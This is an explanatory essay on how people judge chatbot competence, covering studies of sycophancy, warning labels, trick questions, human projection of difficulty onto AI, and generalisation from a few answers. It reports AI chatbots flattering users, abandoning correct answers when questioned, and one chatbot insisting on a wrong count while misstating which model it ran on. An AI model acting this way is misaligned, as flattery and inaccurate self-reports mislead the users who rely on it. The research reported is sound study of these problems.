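Heavy flattery can lower people's opinion of a chatbot. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, wrote replies to people describing a conflict at work or in their personal lives. The replies were critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic or "hyper-sycophantic", which meant they glorified the user's point of view. About 500 people rated the replies to personal conflicts, and about 500 others rated the replies to work conflicts.

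This study measured competence, trust and warmth separately. For competence, participants rated how competent, credible and knowledgeable the AI seemed. Ratings of competence and trust rose from critical replies to neutral or affirmative ones, then fell for sycophantic ones, most clearly in conflicts at work. Warmth ratings also usually peaked with affirmative replies, but in personal disputes about relationships they rose again for the most extreme flattery. Someone in a painful quarrel may find lavish support comforting without thinking the AI is a competent adviser.

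The participants may have been more alert to flattery than ordinary users. They read a series of replies, which made the extreme ones stand out, and were asked whether the AI seemed to exaggerate its praise or side with the user just to please them. Few people ask themselves these questions while chatting about their own problems. Yu and Rau had ten current models answer real descriptions of conflicts and had other models score the answers for sycophancy. Most scores were low to moderate, so the flattery users normally encounter may be too mild to put them off.

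Yu and Rau's results fit the earlier experiments better than they first appear to. Cheng and colleagues compared support with criticism, and Yu and Rau's participants also responded badly to criticism. Naveed and Fain's objective version, which challenged people more than the others did, also got the lowest ratings. Across these studies, the evidence that disagreement lowers approval of a chatbot is more consistent than the evidence that extra flattery raises it. For judged competence, the best evidence favours a mildly supportive chatbot.

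### Warning people about flattery

If people mistake agreement for competence because they don't know that chatbots tend to agree, telling them might help. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this idea, which some lawmakers have taken up. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI. The third group's banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the fourth group's banner added that this can harm relationships and well-being.

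The plain AI label made no detectable difference. Both more explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But they did not significantly change how right people thought they had been in the conflict, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic AI without reducing its influence on them.

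That contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because all the effects were small. The strongest warning lowered performance trust by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, and people's belief that they were right by 0.09, which was not. These effects are almost the same size, and the study can't rule out a slightly larger effect on that belief. The evidence is clearer for willingness to make amends, where the estimated effect of the strongest warning was close to zero. None of the labels came close to making people disregard what the chatbot told them.

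Even a perfect reasoner wouldn't disregard a chatbot's agreement. United Nations University explains that a sycophantic answer still contains some real information, so even users who know about the bias can't just ignore it. In the earlier example, agreement from a source that agrees by default 80% of the time had a ratio of 1.04, and a user who knew the source's habits would be right to give it that much weight. But users don't know the 80% figure, and they can't work out from a banner saying a chatbot "may" agree too readily whether to treat its agreement as worth 1.04 or 1.3.

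Users can get better evidence by keeping their opinions out of the question. If Ruth asks what the two lines on her bill mean without saying what she suspects, the chatbot has less to agree with, so its answer is closer to the independent judgement that the first calculation assumed. She can also describe the same situation from the other side in a new conversation. Naveed and Fain did this with 1,591 pairs of accounts, each pair describing one conflict from opposite sides. The baseline model told both parties that they were not at fault in 24.6% of the pairs, and the strongly sycophantic version did so in 62.7%.

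Asking "Are you sure?" is a poorer test, because a sycophantic model may treat the question as a sign that the user wants a different answer. All four of Naveed and Fain's versions sometimes abandoned a correct answer when a user questioned it, at rates from 4.2% for the objective version to 15.4% for the strongly sycophantic one. A user who sees a chatbot change its answer can't tell which answer was right.

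## Errors, trick questions and what they show

In September 2026 a content creator who goes by Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen". It answered three, but there are four. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes the viral clip, in which the chatbot spelled the word correctly, still counted three, and kept to that number each time Husk objected. It also said that its underlying model, GPT-6, was "pretty much" the smartest there was.

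That was wrong too. An OpenAI employee replied that the voice mode was running on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass a question to a stronger model but hadn't done so here. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Willison (2026), GPT-Live delegates questions that need a web search, deeper reasoning or more complex work. Counting letters doesn't sound like complex work, which may be why the weaker model answered without delegating.

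Another popular trick question is whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Some chatbots have recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

Suppose Ruth's friend sends her the "seventeen" clip in reply to her prediction about her doctor. The friend's argument might go like this:

1. The chatbot failed an easy task.
2. Whoever fails easy tasks will also fail harder ones.
3. Medicine is harder than counting letters.
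4. So the chatbot is not competent to do a doctor's job.

The clip supports the first premise, but only for GPT-Live-1. It can't show how often that model makes the mistake, because people post failures and ignore correct answers. If a million people asked a chatbot the same question and it was right 99% of the time, it would still give 10,000 wrong answers. The mistake was probably not a fluke, though, because Gizmodo reported in July that GPT-Live-1 had answered "two" when Husk asked it the same question.

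"Easy" in the first premise means easy for people. The argument works only if tasks that are easy for people are also easy for chatbots, which the second premise assumes.

### Why easy mistakes count against people

If a man who says he is an accountant can't add 17 and 25, most people will doubt his competence without checking his other work. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) describes the reasoning behind such judgements with an "Ability Model", in which the chance of success rises with a person's ability, θ, and falls with a task's difficulty, δ. The model also assumes that success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and that failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy.

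Designers of school tests use formulas with these properties. A common one is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Take a competent person with θ = 2 and a weak one with θ = 0, and give each an easy question (δ = −2) and a hard one (δ = 2):

| Result | Competent person | Weak person | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the easy question | 98.2% | 88.1% | 1.1 |
| Fails the easy question | 1.8% | 11.9% | 0.15 |
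| Solves the hard question | 50% | 11.9% | 4.2 |
| Fails the hard question | 50% | 88.1% | 0.57 |

An observer who starts with a 50% estimate that someone is competent should lower it to 13% after a mistake on the easy question, but only to 36% after a mistake on the hard one. Solving the hard question should raise the estimate to 81%, but solving the easy one only to 53%.

Two AI systems might make mistakes that have nothing to do with what people find difficult. If the better system fails 5% of questions at every level of difficulty and the worse one fails 15%, a user who thinks there is a 50% chance they are talking to the better system should lower that estimate to 25% after one failure, whether the question was easy or hard, because the worse system is three times as likely to fail. One success should raise the estimate from 50% to only 53%.

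Someone who judged these systems by the figures for people would underrate them after a mistake on an easy question, lowering the estimate to 13% instead of 25%. After a success on a hard question, the same person would overrate them, raising the estimate to 81% instead of 53%. With these invented numbers, overrating is the larger error.

Dreyfuss and Raux call the assumption behind both errors "human projection": people take what is hard or easy for humans to be hard or easy for an AI system. They represent it with a number λ between 0 and 1:

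perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

A person with λ = 1 judges a chatbot's tasks entirely by human standards, while a person with λ = 0 knows which tasks are hard for the chatbot.

### Predicting ChatGPT's maths results

To measure projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people was a poor guide to an AI's performance. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and gave them to adults online and to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5. They defined a question's difficulty as the percentage of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. But it failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, so some of its mistakes were on questions that hardly any adult missed.

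The researchers then asked 222 people to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen person had answered various questions correctly, and 911 others to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had. Both groups tried the questions themselves and could earn money for accurate predictions.

On average, people put ChatGPT's chance of success at 80%, very close to its actual success rate. But they overestimated it on the easiest questions (about 90%) and underestimated it on the hardest (65%), because its actual success rate hardly changed with difficulty. For every 10 points of extra difficulty, their estimates fell by about 3 points, compared with 6.5 points for people predicting a human's results.

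The smaller slope doesn't necessarily mean that people thought difficulty mattered less to ChatGPT. Dreyfuss and Raux found that among the tenth of participants most optimistic about other people's results, estimates of those results fell with difficulty at nearly the same rate as the estimates for ChatGPT. Participants seem to have pictured ChatGPT as a very good maths student, who also finds hard questions harder.

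That guess was reasonable for someone who had never seen ChatGPT's results by level of difficulty, and it would have been right for some kinds of question. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on 160 items that required finding a likely explanation. On items that at least three quarters of the models got right, 85% of people were also right, compared with 49% on items that at least three quarters of the models failed. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) also found that people and models share some mistakes in everyday reasoning.

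Kelly and colleagues compared people's accuracy with that of 18 recent models on simple questions of various kinds. Models tended to do worse on the kinds of question that people did better on, with a correlation of −0.64 across 19 categories. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. People found counting objects and reading text in images easiest, but the models were less accurate on these than on most other tasks. The researchers had chosen questions that made models fail, and the people and models answered partly different sets, so the figures can't show who was better overall. But they do suggest that how hard a question is for people can still be a misleading guide to how hard it is for current models.

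Researchers call this uneven profile "jaggedness". To allow for it, a novice has to know which kinds of question get harder for AI as they get harder for people, and they won't learn that from a conversation with a chatbot.

### What people learn from one answer

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested how much a single result changes people's minds. Participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different problem that was either very easy or very hard for people, and then made a new estimate. *Human learning about AI performance* (Raux, 2023), the plan registered before the experiment, predicted that failing an easy problem would lower estimates more than failing a hard one, and that solving a hard problem would raise them more than solving an easy one.

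Both predictions held, but difficulty mattered more after successes. Each extra point of difficulty added 0.16 points to people's estimates after a success, and 0.08 after a failure. Over the range of difficulty in the experiment, a hard success raised estimates about 13 percentage points more than an easy one, while an easy failure lowered them about 5 points more than a hard one.

Part of this difference may arise because the problem whose solution participants had to predict was always hard, so a success on another hard problem was also a success on a similar problem. Participants could predict one success from the other without a theory of general ability. Still, the result suggests that projection can make people overrate AI as well as underrate it. Ruth's verdict relies on projection as much as her friend's does. She was impressed that the chatbot could give the date when Louis XIV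 revoked the Edict of Nantes, because a person who knows that date has usually read some history.

### Giving an AI too much work

In the next experiment, people decided 60 times whether to delegate a maths problem to a human or an AI. They learned each time whether their choice had succeeded, so they had many chances to correct their first impressions. Half the problems were "blue" and half "green". Humans solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was therefore to give blue problems to humans and green ones to the AI.

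Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically why someone who projects human difficulty onto AI may never settle on that policy. When the AI beats humans on the green problems, this person concludes that it has more ability. In the Ability Model, whoever has more ability does at least as well on every task, so the AI should be given the blue problems too. The model therefore predicts that people will give the AI either both kinds of problem or neither.

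For 59 participants, the AI had a name, its answers appeared as if someone were typing them, and the instructions described it as an active agent. For another 58, the instructions presented it as a neutral "black box". At the end, everyone chose who would do 10 more problems of each colour:

| Final decision | Human-like AI | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| AI for all the problems | 34% | 15% |
| AI for green, humans for blue | 55% | 73% |

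A third of the people who worked with the human-like AI still gave it too much to do after 60 rounds of feedback. But the groups were small, and more than half of the people in each group found the best policy. The mistake also made little difference to the score. On the success rates above, giving everything to the AI would produce an average of 13.2 right answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 for the best policy and 10.1 for using only humans.

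The experiment suggests that conversational features such as a name and a typing effect can make people like a chatbot and also encourage them to expect it to succeed and fail in the same ways a person would. By contrast, people don't usually assume that a spreadsheet can give sensible advice about whether to take a loan just because it can calculate the repayments.

### Strange mistakes and reasonable ones

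Mistakes can also seem more or less human. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org that answers questions about pregnancy and parenting. Dewey usually gives useful answers but sometimes misunderstands the question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, one wrong answer might explain where in the car to install the seat, and another might recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person might make the first mistake and would hardly ever make the second.

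The researchers found pairs of real conversations like this, in which other parents had rated both answers equally useless but one much more reasonable. They showed 451 current or expecting parents the reasonable mistakes and 454 the unreasonable ones. Both groups thought less of Dewey afterwards, but trust fell 75% more among those who saw the unreasonable mistakes. When offered a link to the chatbot or to some parenting articles, 39% of those who saw unreasonable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw reasonable ones. Few people in either group then used it, about 6 (1.3%) after unreasonable mistakes and about 15 (3.3%) after reasonable ones.

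Dreyfuss and Raux regard the extra loss of trust as a mistake, because a bizarre answer doesn't show that Dewey is bad at its job in the way it would for a human adviser. But the parents saw only failed conversations, so they had little evidence to weigh against a bizarre answer. They also couldn't have known that bizarre answers and sensible misunderstandings were equally weak evidence of how Dewey usually performs.

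Bizarre mistakes are in one respect safer than plausible ones, because they are easier to notice. A parent who asks about car seats and gets advice on baby food will ask again. If the answer instead recommends the wrong seat for the child's weight, the parent may follow it because it looks reasonable. If strange mistakes put people off more than plausible ones do, a developer who wants to keep users has an incentive to make mistakes look more human, even if they become no rarer.

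People also project human preferences onto AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict the choices GPT-4o would make on behalf of a user. Their average predictions were substantially closer to what other people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

### An experiment that found no extra penalty

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected mistakes on easy tasks to put people off more than mistakes on hard ones, but did not find this. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a row of three boxes to a branching arrangement of seven. The tool made one, three or five mistakes, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

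More mistakes led to lower bids. The average was 27 cents after one mistake, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. But people who saw the mistakes on easy diagrams bid 23 cents and those who saw them on hard diagrams bid 25 cents, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

The experiment doesn't rule out a modest penalty for easy mistakes. Two extra mistakes lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, and a difficulty effect of that size would fall within the margin of error. Bids also seem to have been an insensitive measure. With a 50-cent reward, a tool that works 90% of the time is worth about 45 cents per attempt and one that works half the time is worth 25 cents, yet average bids differed by only 6 cents. On a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, people reacted significantly worse to easy mistakes. A further analysis suggested that difficulty might matter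 more to people who rarely read or watch anything about AI.

The two research teams also gave people very different evidence. Dreyfuss and Raux showed one result on a maths problem that either nearly everyone or hardly anyone could solve. Anthis and colleagues showed ten results, in order of difficulty, followed by a summary, and even their hardest diagram had only seven boxes. Their participants could see how often the tool failed and on which diagrams, so they had less need for assumptions about what a mistake reveals.

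Anthis and colleagues similarly suggest that people can rely on a tool with an unhuman pattern of mistakes as long as the pattern is clear. For example, people use calculators without hesitation, though calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and can't do anything else. If this is right, we would expect the friend who has seen one clip to overreact to it, and someone who uses a chatbot for the same job every day to be less affected by another odd mistake. But experience doesn't help everyone, since some people in the delegation experiment misjudged the AI even after 60 results.

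Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described a related finding, "algorithm aversion", in 2015. People tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and they judge it more harshly than a human adviser who makes a similar one. This differs from projection, which concerns the task the mistake was on rather than who made it, so a person could show either without the other. A manager might drop a forecasting program after any bad forecast, however difficult the case, but forgive a colleague for the same error.

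Other studies have found the opposite, that people prefer algorithms' advice to humans'. Dreyfuss and Raux think projection may explain some of the conflict, since it makes people too pessimistic after some results and too optimistic after others. Mistakes don't seem to have driven most people away from chatbots. In the survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 81% of respondents said they had encountered inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days, though most of them said it happened only sometimes or rarely.

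### The case for trick questions

A novice can use a trick question to test an AI because she knows the answer. Ruth can count the e's in "seventeen" even though she can't judge an explanation of hospital billing. Her result will be as accurate as a professional tester's, but only for that question on that occasion.

Simple questions can also reveal weaknesses that hard ones don't. Kelly and colleagues collected popular social-media posts about chatbots' elementary mistakes, then wrote new questions that were easy to explain, needed no specialist knowledge and would make a leading model look absurd if it failed. People got 91% of the original questions in the final set right, usually in about a minute. The five best models were nearly perfect on single tries but averaged only 86% when they had to answer a question correctly on every try.

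For some jobs, that difference is decisive. Suppose a warehouse has a model read 50 delivery notes a day. A model that is right 98% of the time will misread an average of one note a day, and someone will have to check all 50 to find it. The model's ability to solve research problems in mathematics doesn't help the warehouse. Kelly and colleagues argue that developers should measure and raise this minimum performance as well as the maximum.

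A mistake on an easy question can also be strong evidence about which model is answering. On a single try in their test, GPT-6 Luna was wrong 25.2% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra 2.2%. A mistake on a randomly chosen question is about 11 times as likely from Luna as from Astra, so someone who thought the two models equally likely should, after seeing one mistake, be about 92% confident that Luna is answering. The absurd mistake in Husk's clip did come from a weaker model than the one the chatbot named.

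The premise that a model that fails easy tasks will also fail harder ones is partly true when comparing models. Models that do badly on simple questions are often small, cheap ones that also tend to do worse at difficult work, but there are exceptions. Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon did better on the test than its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon. A weak model's failure is also little evidence of what the strongest systems can do. Five days before Husk posted the clip, OpenAI had published its AI agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

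A model's mistake on one question is weak evidence of how it will do even on nearly identical questions. When one of the 12 best models failed on any of the four versions of a task, it usually failed on only one and got the other three right on all six tries. If the model had simply lacked the skill, it should have had trouble with all four.

However, different models often failed on the same version. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on a single version, which accounted for 78 failed attempts, while the other three versions together accounted for 11. Someone who tried that version on several chatbots could see nearly all of them fail and conclude that AI can't reason about space, when a slightly different question would have led them to the opposite conclusion.

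### What different tricks test

Trick questions exploit different weaknesses, and a failure matters most to people whose own tasks involve the same weakness.

Some trick questions rely on wording. For example, a model may give the famous answer to a well-known riddle even though one detail has been changed. If the man in Ruth's riddle had broken down on the motorway and pushed his car to a hotel that charged him a fortune, "Monopoly" would have been wrong. The car-wash question is similar, because walking short distances is usually sensible advice. About 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined came from solving the familiar version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise.

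This kind of failure matters to anyone whose problem differs slightly from the usual one. The chatbot's account of Ruth's two charges may be the normal explanation for such lines. But if her hospital had entered the same charge twice, she would need a chatbot that noticed what was unusual about her bill. An altered riddle tests this better than the original riddle she used, which a model could answer from memory.

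Other trick questions test perception, for example by asking a model to count partly hidden objects in a picture or follow an arrow. Perception errors made up about 73% of the wrong answers in the test, and giving a model more time to think barely reduced them. When Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high effort, its score for getting every version right every time rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Ruth therefore has good reason to type out the figures on her bill instead of uploading a photograph, but these errors don't justify distrusting a written explanation of what the figures mean.

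The "seventeen" mistake in counting letters was partly a failure to use information the chatbot had already produced, since it had spelled the word correctly before giving the wrong total. Kelly and colleagues found similar mistakes in simple text tasks, where a model sometimes worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. The smallest models made 111 of the 132 mistakes on such tasks. Because the working and the final answer may disagree, users have reason to read both.

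Trick questions can also ask about things the model can't know, such as last night's football match or a treaty that never existed. A model without access to the news can't know the score, so the useful evidence is whether it admits this or makes one up. In the test, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers didn't check how often the models hedged when they were right, so the figures don't show whose doubts are most useful.

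People fall for questions like this too. When Kelly and colleagues tried out one question about an event that never happened, three of the four people who answered it named a real treaty. Few people would conclude from this that those three were unfit to do their jobs.

Finally, a tester can argue with a correct answer until the chatbot gives in. Kelly and colleagues didn't test this because each of their questions was a single exchange, but the experiments on sycophancy show that a model can abandon a correct answer. GPT-Live-1 showed the opposite fault in the "seventeen" clip, where it resisted pressure from a user who was correct. A more pliable model would have ended up with the right number. Whether a chatbot should stand firm depends on who is right, so this test is useful only to someone who knows the answer.

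### When ordinary users look for faults

Husk is a practised tester whose audience expects chatbots to fail. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 ordinary people in the United States to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. They held 551 conversations with it, mostly about subjects related to their everyday use, and could flag anything that seemed wrong.

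Participants often failed to find the problems they expected in the chatbot. Afterwards, they considered it more trustworthy on average, whether or not they had found a problem. Those who trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag anything.

Trusting a chatbot more after it passes a test is reasonable if a bad chatbot would probably have failed. Suppose a fair chatbot would get through someone's questions without a visible problem 95% of the time, and a biased one 60% of the time. A clean result is then about 1.6 times as likely from the fair chatbot, and should raise a 50% estimate that the chatbot is fair to 61%. But if the questions are so obvious that the biased chatbot would pass 90% of the time, a clean result is less than 1.1 times as likely from the fair one, and the estimate should rise to only 51%.

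The participants' questions may have been closer to the second kind. According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, users tended to look for obvious problems, such as political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts. Someone might confirm that a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb but never notice that it gives different career advice to men and women. To find that difference, they would have to ask the same question twice, changing only the person's sex, and compare the answers. Jan Tolsdorf, who led the study's first phase, says lay users initially lack effective strategies for such systematic testing.

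Trust also rose among people who did find problems, which is harder to explain. Some may have been sceptics who expected the chatbot to be full of prejudice, and who had good reason to think better of it after finding only one questionable remark. But Tolsdorf and colleagues think much of the increase came from surface cues, especially how well the chatbot seemed to perform and how useful it was, and from a tendency to treat its replies as deliberate and reasoned. Although participants had set out to find faults, the chatbot's fluency and helpfulness may have influenced them more than the faults they found.

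The errors people miss are likely to be the ones they most need to find. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) gave people real cybersecurity tasks to do with a chatbot that might have been tampered with to give bad advice. Participants did not easily recognise a compromised chatbot, especially when the subject was unfamiliar and the false information was subtle. They would have had no trouble spotting a miscount of the e's in "seventeen". The mistakes that novices catch therefore tend to be on easy or familiar tasks, and projection leads people to treat those mistakes as the most revealing. A chatbot that made no absurd mistakes but was often subtly wrong about passwords and firewalls could pass every test they thought of.

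## Generalising from a few questions to everything else

Ruth has asked a chatbot three questions, but she judges its competence at everything anyone might ask it. Her questions are a non-random sample. While a polling company tries to give every voter a chance of being picked, Ruth's sample contains only questions that occurred to her, that she could put into words and that she thought a chatbot might answer. If she never thinks to ask it to translate her grandmother's letters, she won't find out whether it can.

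Non-experts can't tell whether most of the answers they get are right. But in interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants said they could generally tell whether ChatGPT was right, especially on subjects they already knew. One participant sometimes suspected a mistake because the wording seemed odd, but this doesn't help with wrong answers that are well written.

Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot 40 questions in a month and can check the answers to ten of them. The chatbot gets 95% of those right, but only 80% of the other thirty. Based on the answers she can check, Ruth would estimate its success rate at about 95%, but the true rate is about 84%. If she asked 4,000 questions of the same kinds, her estimate would become more precise but stay close to 95%.

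To get from the answers she has marked to all the others, Ruth needs some rule about which successes and failures go together.

### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this rule the human generalization function. They write *f* for a model, *x* for a question, and b(*x* | *f*) for the probability a person gives to the model answering *x* correctly. The person then sees how the model answers a different question, *x*′. Her new belief about the first question is b(*x* | *x*′, *f*), and the change in her belief is:

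Δ = b(*x* | *x*′, *f*) − b(*x* | *f*)

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 70% chance that the chatbot can explain a letter from her insurer. If she raises this to 75% after the chatbot correctly dates the Edict of Nantes, Δ is 5 percentage points.

A person could arrive at such a rule by having a view about how strongly success on one question is correlated with success on the other. Suppose she gives the model a 70% chance on each question and thinks the correlation is ρ. Her belief about *x* should then be:

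- 0.7 + 0.3ρ after a right answer to *x*′
- 0.7 − 0.7ρ after a wrong answer to *x*′

If ρ is 0, neither a right answer nor a wrong one should change her estimate. If ρ is 0.5, a right answer should raise it to 85% and a wrong one should lower it to 35%. Someone who expects a model to succeed should therefore react more strongly to a failure than to a success, even if she has no prejudice against machines.

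### Which answers change people's minds

Vafa and colleagues measured the function with an online survey. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, then gave a new estimate. Each person did this for 15 pairs of questions. The researchers drew on 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two well-known benchmarks. The subjects ranged from chemistry and law to keeping track of football players who swap positions.

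In a pilot survey with randomly chosen pairs, most answers changed nobody's mind. Pairs that don't change beliefs reveal little about how people generalise, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would. They drew most of the next batch from the tenth of pairs it ranked highest. They repeated this over seven stages and added a final round for testing, for a total of 18,972 examples.

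The test round had 492 pairs, each with responses from at least eight people. Given one pair that changed most people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time. A simple formula that used only whether the model had answered *x*′ correctly was right 60% of the time, and one that also used whether both questions came from the same task was right 69% of the time. People's generalisations therefore follow a pattern that depends on more than the subject of the questions. GPT-4, given ten examples of people's responses, scored only 64%.

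BERT predicted that a wrong answer about chemistry was likely to change people's beliefs about a question on metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom was unlikely to affect their beliefs about arithmetic. It also predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would make little difference to beliefs about a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer was more likely to change them. This is what one would expect if people assume that questions hard for humans are also hard for AI. One participant gave the reason "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

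Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that beliefs would change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures are probably too high, because BERT learned mainly from pairs chosen to change people's beliefs. The correlation formula predicts this difference if people expected the model to do well.

A smaller experiment tested whether the rule works. Participants saw answers to chemistry and logic questions, knowing that some came from people and some from AI systems but not which were which. Their confident predictions about the next answer were correct more often when it came from a person, both when they expected it to be right and when they expected it to be wrong. Prejudice for or against AI can't explain this, because they didn't know the source of each answer. Their rule suited people's strengths and weaknesses better than those of the language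 models. However, the human answers came from only 15 people and covered just two kinds of question.

### How a better model can lead to worse decisions

People use a model for the questions they think it can answer, so its results depend on their beliefs as well as its competence. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that always get arithmetic right. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind.

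Suppose there are 30 questions of each type. A user who correctly sees the first model's limits gives it only the 30 arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. A user who has seen the second model do arithmetic and advanced calculus assumes that it can do everything in between, so she gives it all 90 questions. She gets 60 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and believes them all, even the wrong ones. This happens even though the second model does at least as well as the first on every question.

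Whether she is worse off depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −α, using the model leaves her better off on average only when the chance of a right answer is above α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99, as it might be for a question about drug doses.

The researchers scored eight models on how well people's beliefs would match the models' results, giving wrong answers α times as much weight as right ones. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569 out of 1. At the 99% threshold, it had the worst, 0.379. Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, had the best, 0.392. The researchers suggest that people who see a large model do well become too confident about what else it can do. GPT-4 gets more questions right, and each right answer can raise people's confidence in its other answers, including wrong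 ones.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is tiny and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The researchers also used BERT to estimate people's beliefs instead of asking people who had tried the eight models. In addition, the score doesn't account for how many mistakes a model makes. At the 99% threshold, it depends almost entirely on how confident people would be about the questions a model got wrong, which BERT estimated at a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. The figures therefore suggest that people would be no better at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes than Alpaca's, but they don't show that GPT-4's users would believe more wrong answers in total.

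All eight models are now obsolete, but *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to think the problem will outlast them. Gans represents an AI's knowledge as points scattered at random along a line. The AI estimates whatever lies between the points, and its errors tend to be larger in wider gaps. Users care about how reliable the AI is on their own question, but usually see only rough signals of its overall quality. Scaling up the AI adds points, which improves average quality but leaves the gaps uneven.

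Users' questions also fall in wide gaps more often than users might expect. If half the gaps are 1 unit wide and half are 9, the average width is 5, but nine out of ten randomly placed questions fall in a wide gap.

### Expecting one general ability

How far people generalise depends on how strongly they expect an AI's abilities to be correlated. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) estimated this expected correlation directly in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*. (This is a different team from the one that tested 18 models on easy questions.) They had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, people estimated their own score and a partner's, who was either another person or an AI. Two thirds of the participants then learned the real scores.

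The researchers chose language models whose accuracy on each topic roughly matched that of the human partners. They analysed the estimates with item response theory, the approach behind the school-test formula in which success depends on ability minus difficulty. They gave each partner a separate ability for each of the four topics and calculated how strongly participants seemed to think these abilities were correlated.

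Participants expected performance to be much more correlated across topics for AI partners than for human ones, even when they got regular feedback. They did notice some strengths and weaknesses, since a statistical model with four abilities fitted their estimates better than a model with one. But they were slow to judge the topics separately. After the first round with a less accurate AI, they lowered their estimates on all four topics, even though their first estimates for maths and video games had already been too low.

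Participants also expected more of AI than of people overall. Without feedback, they thought an AI partner would beat their own score by an average of 3 points out of 12, compared with 0.8 points for a human partner. In the last of the 16 sets, those who had received feedback still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people.

Participants may have been sensible to assume high correlations between topics at first, since real models that are better at one thing are often better at others too. The AI partner's profile was uneven partly because the researchers had picked language models separately for each topic to match the human scores. The participants' clearer mistake was changing their expectations so little after up to 15 sets of results.

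*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment with one simulated assistant, whose accuracy was fixed in advance at 30% for spotting grammatical errors, 60% for planning a day trip and 90% for answering questions about pictures. The 240 participants did ten items of each task, in varying order. For each item, they decided whether to let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of getting the next item right.

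Participants carried their opinions from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher that someone rated the assistant's accuracy at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Suppose one person finishes the picture task thinking the assistant is right 85% of the time, and another finishes the grammar task thinking 45%. If both move on to planning trips, the first will start with an estimate about 12 to 17 points higher, even though they are using the same assistant.

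Biswas and colleagues consider the tasks unrelated, so they count any carry-over between them as irrational. That standard seems too strict. Someone who doesn't know whether an assistant runs on a strong or a weak model can reasonably learn something about its trip planning from its grammar. In this experiment, however, that inference was misleading, because the assistant was bad at one task and very good at the other.

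Within each task, participants learned too slowly. Suppose someone's estimate is 50%, and she holds it as firmly as if she had already seen four answers. By Bayes' theorem, one right answer should raise it by 0.5/5, or 10 points, to 60%. Participants changed their estimates by only about half as much as the theorem required. The researchers worked out how firmly people held their beliefs by asking how they would react to the next right or wrong answer, so careless replies could account for part of the shortfall.

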